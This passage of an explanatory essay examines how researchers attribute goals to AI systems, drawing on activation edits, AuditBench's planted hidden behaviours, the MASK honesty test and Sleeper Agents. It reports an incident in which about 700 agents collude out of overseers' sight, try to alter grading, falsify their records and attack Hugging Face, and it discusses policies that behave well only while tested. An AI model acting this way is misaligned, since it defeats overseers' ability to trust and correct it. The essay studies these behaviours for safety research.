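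They also recorded how the activations changed when they added cheese to a maze, and subtracted that difference while the network was running. This made the mouse much less likely to go to the cheese. A similar edit, based on mazes whose top right corner was higher up, made it more likely to go to the corner. The two edits did not interfere with each other when combined. This is some reason to say that the network has two goals rather than one conditional goal, because an engineer can weaken one tendency and strengthen the other.

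However, it isn't clear that the researchers found goals in Ngo and colleagues' sense. The 11 channels represent where the cheese is, which makes them more like a belief than a desire. Subtracting the effect of the cheese often seemed to stop the network from detecting it, but adding the same effect didn't draw the mouse to the cheese more strongly. The experiments also didn't show that the network predicts the outcomes of its moves. It may just move towards whatever location these channels mark, which would satisfy the predictive definition of a goal but not the representational one.

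### Language models with hidden behaviours

In the CoinRun and maze experiments, nobody knew in advance what the networks had learned. Researchers can check their methods more easily on a model if they have planted a behaviour in it themselves. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such language models, partly with techniques from *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025). Each is a version of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, trained to act as a fictional assistant called PRISM-4 with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country.

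To plant the behaviours, the researchers trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which PRISM-4 had behaved that way. They then used one of two methods to train each model not to confess when asked.

The documents offer a limited test of whether an attributed disposition can predict behaviour that nobody trained directly. They described what PRISM-4 does without demonstrating it, and this was enough to make a model do it when told that it was PRISM-4. The test is limited because the documents named the behaviour, so the model only had to act out a description. A planted objective that led to conduct the training material never mentioned would be stronger evidence. The finished models don't provide even the limited test, because the training against confession included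 conversations that showed the behaviour.

Sheshadri and colleagues then had another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigate each of the 56 models. It could always chat with the model it was investigating and, in most conditions, had one extra tool. At the end, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any was right.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---:|
| None | 35.5% |
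| Has the model continue plain text, with many generated openings | 58.0% |
| Has the model write the user's next message, with many generated openings | 53.2% |
| Supplies the start of the model's reply, with many generated openings | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations by an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Shifts the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools used only the models' outputs. Tools for reading or changing activations helped with some models, mainly those trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. They made little difference with models trained on demonstrations.

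The experiment does not establish that behaviour is the better evidence. Some of the tools gave informative results when the researchers tested them separately, but the investigator used them too little, couldn't tell useful results from noise, or failed to turn useful results into a hypothesis. The experiment also favours behavioural methods, because the model would show every planted behaviour in the right conversation. Flattery, for instance, appears in ordinary replies, and the investigator usually found it just by chatting with the model.

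### Unknown beliefs and unknown goals

Smith and colleagues explain why finding a language model's goal can be harder than finding an animal's. In their account, knowing any two of an agent's beliefs, desires and actions helps an observer predict the third. Animals mostly want to feed, flee, fight or mate, so an observer who sees what an animal does can often infer what it believes. An observer of a language model usually knows only its actions, which many combinations of beliefs and desires could explain.

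A small calculation shows what is missing. Suppose a system takes a precaution whenever the probability $p$ that someone will check its work, multiplied by the loss $L$ from failing the check, is greater than the cost of the precaution $c$:

$$pL>c.$$

An observer who varies the cost of the precaution could find that the system takes it whenever the cost is below 1.8. This fits both a system that is almost sure of a check but doesn't mind failing much ($p=0.9$, $L=2$) and one that thinks a check is unlikely but cares a great deal about failing ($p=0.2$, $L=9$). More such observations would measure the product $pL$ more precisely without separating its factors. To separate them, the observer has to change the system's belief by a known amount, for example by telling it that nobody will check, and has to know that the system believed this.

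That is difficult with language models because it is often unclear how they interpret what they read. Smith and colleagues discuss a test from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, in which the model is a secret service agent who has to hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that everything was secure, which the benchmark would count as dishonest. But the reply also described the agent snapping to attention and keeping his face a mask of professional calm. If the model took the exchange for fiction, its goal may have been to write a good scene, and it was not trying to mislead anyone.

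They tested how seriously models take such prompts. When asked directly, most of the models rated most of the benchmark's scenarios as much less plausible than prompts from real users. Telling a model to stop role-playing and describe itself nearly always worked. By contrast, when Gemini was told that it *was* Qwen, a different company's model, it was very hard to persuade otherwise. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have the same effect. They take this as a sign that the first instruction had changed what Gemini believed about itself.

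Looking inside the model won't automatically fill in the missing parts of the triangle. An activation that tracks "this is fiction" would be good evidence about belief, but researchers would have to establish that it means this by comparing it with behaviour in cases where the answer seems clear. There may also be no exact answer to find. Smith and colleagues describe someone who gets to the office and says they left their keycard at home. Several beliefs about where it is, such as on the bed, in the bedroom or in a coat pocket, would predict what they do next, and there may be no fact about which one they hold.

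### A motive from the records

After an incident in July 2026, investigators had to attribute a motive to hundreds of AI agents from what the agents had written and done. OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks in which an agent proves it has succeeded by submitting a piece of data called a flag. Agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on the website Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports the findings of three outside researchers, two from the evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research.

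METR concluded that the main motive for the attack on a site that might hold material about a test seemed to be finding out how the automatic scorer worked. Stealing the answers would be the more obvious motive, but several pieces of evidence favour METR's conclusion.

Most importantly, the agents didn't need the answers. Greenblatt (2026) says in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents had found a universal cheat within four hours. Days before the attack, they could already produce a valid flag for any of the tasks, so an agent that only wanted flags had no reason to go on.

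The agents' own writing explains why they did this. They had read the ExploitGym paper and inferred that the scorer would examine the record of each run and reject any flag not obtained in the intended way. Many of them had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, so they looked for a way to make a cheat appear legitimate. They called an agent "poisoned" if its record already showed the flag, and sometimes warned newcomers not to look. In their larger joint projects, they tried to alter the test's targets, records or grading, and the attack grew out of this work. These actions would not make sense if the agents had been looking for answers.

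The belief behind all this effort was false. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never implemented the check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had. An observer who assumed that the agents wanted to pass the test and had accurate beliefs would have predicted that they would submit their flags and stop. The same goal with the false belief predicts what they did. Without the written reasoning, an observer might well have decided that the agents weren't trying to pass the test, instead of realising that they held a false belief.

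One reason for caution is that the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, so they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Some of the communication was missing. The agents under investigation had also tried to falsify their own records, and had succeeded in small passages of about 7 per cent of the transcripts that METR evaluated. This weakens the evidence somewhat, though an agent trying to look innocent to a scorer would have little reason to invent messages about fooling that scorer.

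A single motive may also not fit all 700 agents. One agent coordinated much of the work, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received assignments that came from it, directly or through others. An agent's assignment might predict its next few actions better than any goal about the scorer. Some agents risked failing their own task by running experiments to get information for the group. The goal "pass my own task" doesn't predict these experiments very well, though it does better for agents that thought they were already poisoned, since they had less to lose.

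Under the predictive definition, written reasoning can count as more behaviour to predict, and the motive METR chose predicts the messages as well as the actions. Someone who thinks that goals are internal can treat the reasoning as evidence about inner workings, but also has to assume that it reflects the computation that produced the actions. Smith and colleagues accept such reasoning as evidence about current models when it includes an explicit statement of intent, but they note that it isn't always faithful and that future models may not reason in readable words.

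### A policy that behaves well only in tests

The agents in the Hugging Face incident wrote down what they were trying to do. A policy that doesn't reveal its goal while it thinks someone is testing it is a more difficult case. Ngo and colleagues describe how training could produce one. Suppose a policy has an internal goal that differs from the training reward. If it cares only about the immediate future, it acts on its own goal, gets less reward, and training changes it. If it cares about the distant future and understands its situation, it can achieve its goal better by earning full reward throughout training, because training then doesn't push it to change and it can pursue that goal afterwards.

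In terms of Bayes' rule, such a policy defeats any attribution based on tests alone. Let $\delta$ be the probability that, in a given test, it mistakes the test for real use and misbehaves. After $n$ tests without misbehaviour,

$$\frac{P(\text{waiting}\mid\text{tests})}{P(\text{well-behaved}\mid\text{tests})}=(1-\delta)^n\,\frac{P(\text{waiting})}{P(\text{well-behaved})}.$$

If the policy is fooled once in a thousand tests, 5,000 clean tests make the waiting hypothesis about 150 times less likely relative to the other hypothesis. If it is never fooled, $\delta$ is zero and the odds stay equal to the observer's prior odds, even after a million tests. Making tests more realistic therefore helps more than repeating tests that the policy can recognise.

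This doesn't refute the predictive definition. If a goal has to predict everything a policy would do, the waiting policy and the well-behaved one have different goals, although nobody can tell that from the tests. They have the same goal only if goals are defined by behaviour in testing.

Evidence from inside the network can show that a policy distinguishes tests from real use and acts differently as a result. It can also help researchers make the policy act as if the test were over. Mini and colleagues made a mouse run towards cheese that wasn't there by changing the activations that represented the cheese's location. If researchers could find the activations that represent being in a test, they could change those in the same way and watch what the policy did. They could then also apply the predictive definition to behaviour that ordinary tests can't reveal.

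The method has limits, some of which appeared in the mouse example. The edits worked only partially, and a network put into a state that never occurs naturally may behave in ways it never would in use. The method also works only if the network has a shared mechanism for recognising different tests. A lookup table has no such mechanism, and a network might instead recognise tests by many unrelated cues.

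Internal evidence could also show why a policy behaves differently after testing. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained language models to misbehave only when a particular cue appeared. Smith and colleagues ask whether such a model is being strategic or has acquired a reflex. Both kinds of model would behave the same way if the cue were the only sign that the test had ended. But a strategic model should respond to any good evidence that nobody is watching, whereas a model with a reflex should respond only to the cue. An observer who knows which mechanism is at work therefore knows what to expect in untested situations.

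Researchers would still need to know that they had read the internals correctly. Xu and Rivera had no ground truth for their activation classifier, and Smith and colleagues argue that deception detectors have the same problem. Testing a detector requires cases in which a model is known to be pursuing a hidden goal. Models with planted behaviours are the closest substitute, but Smith and colleagues warn that training a model to show a planted behaviour may produce reflexes, and a detector that works on reflexes might miss a model that is planning.
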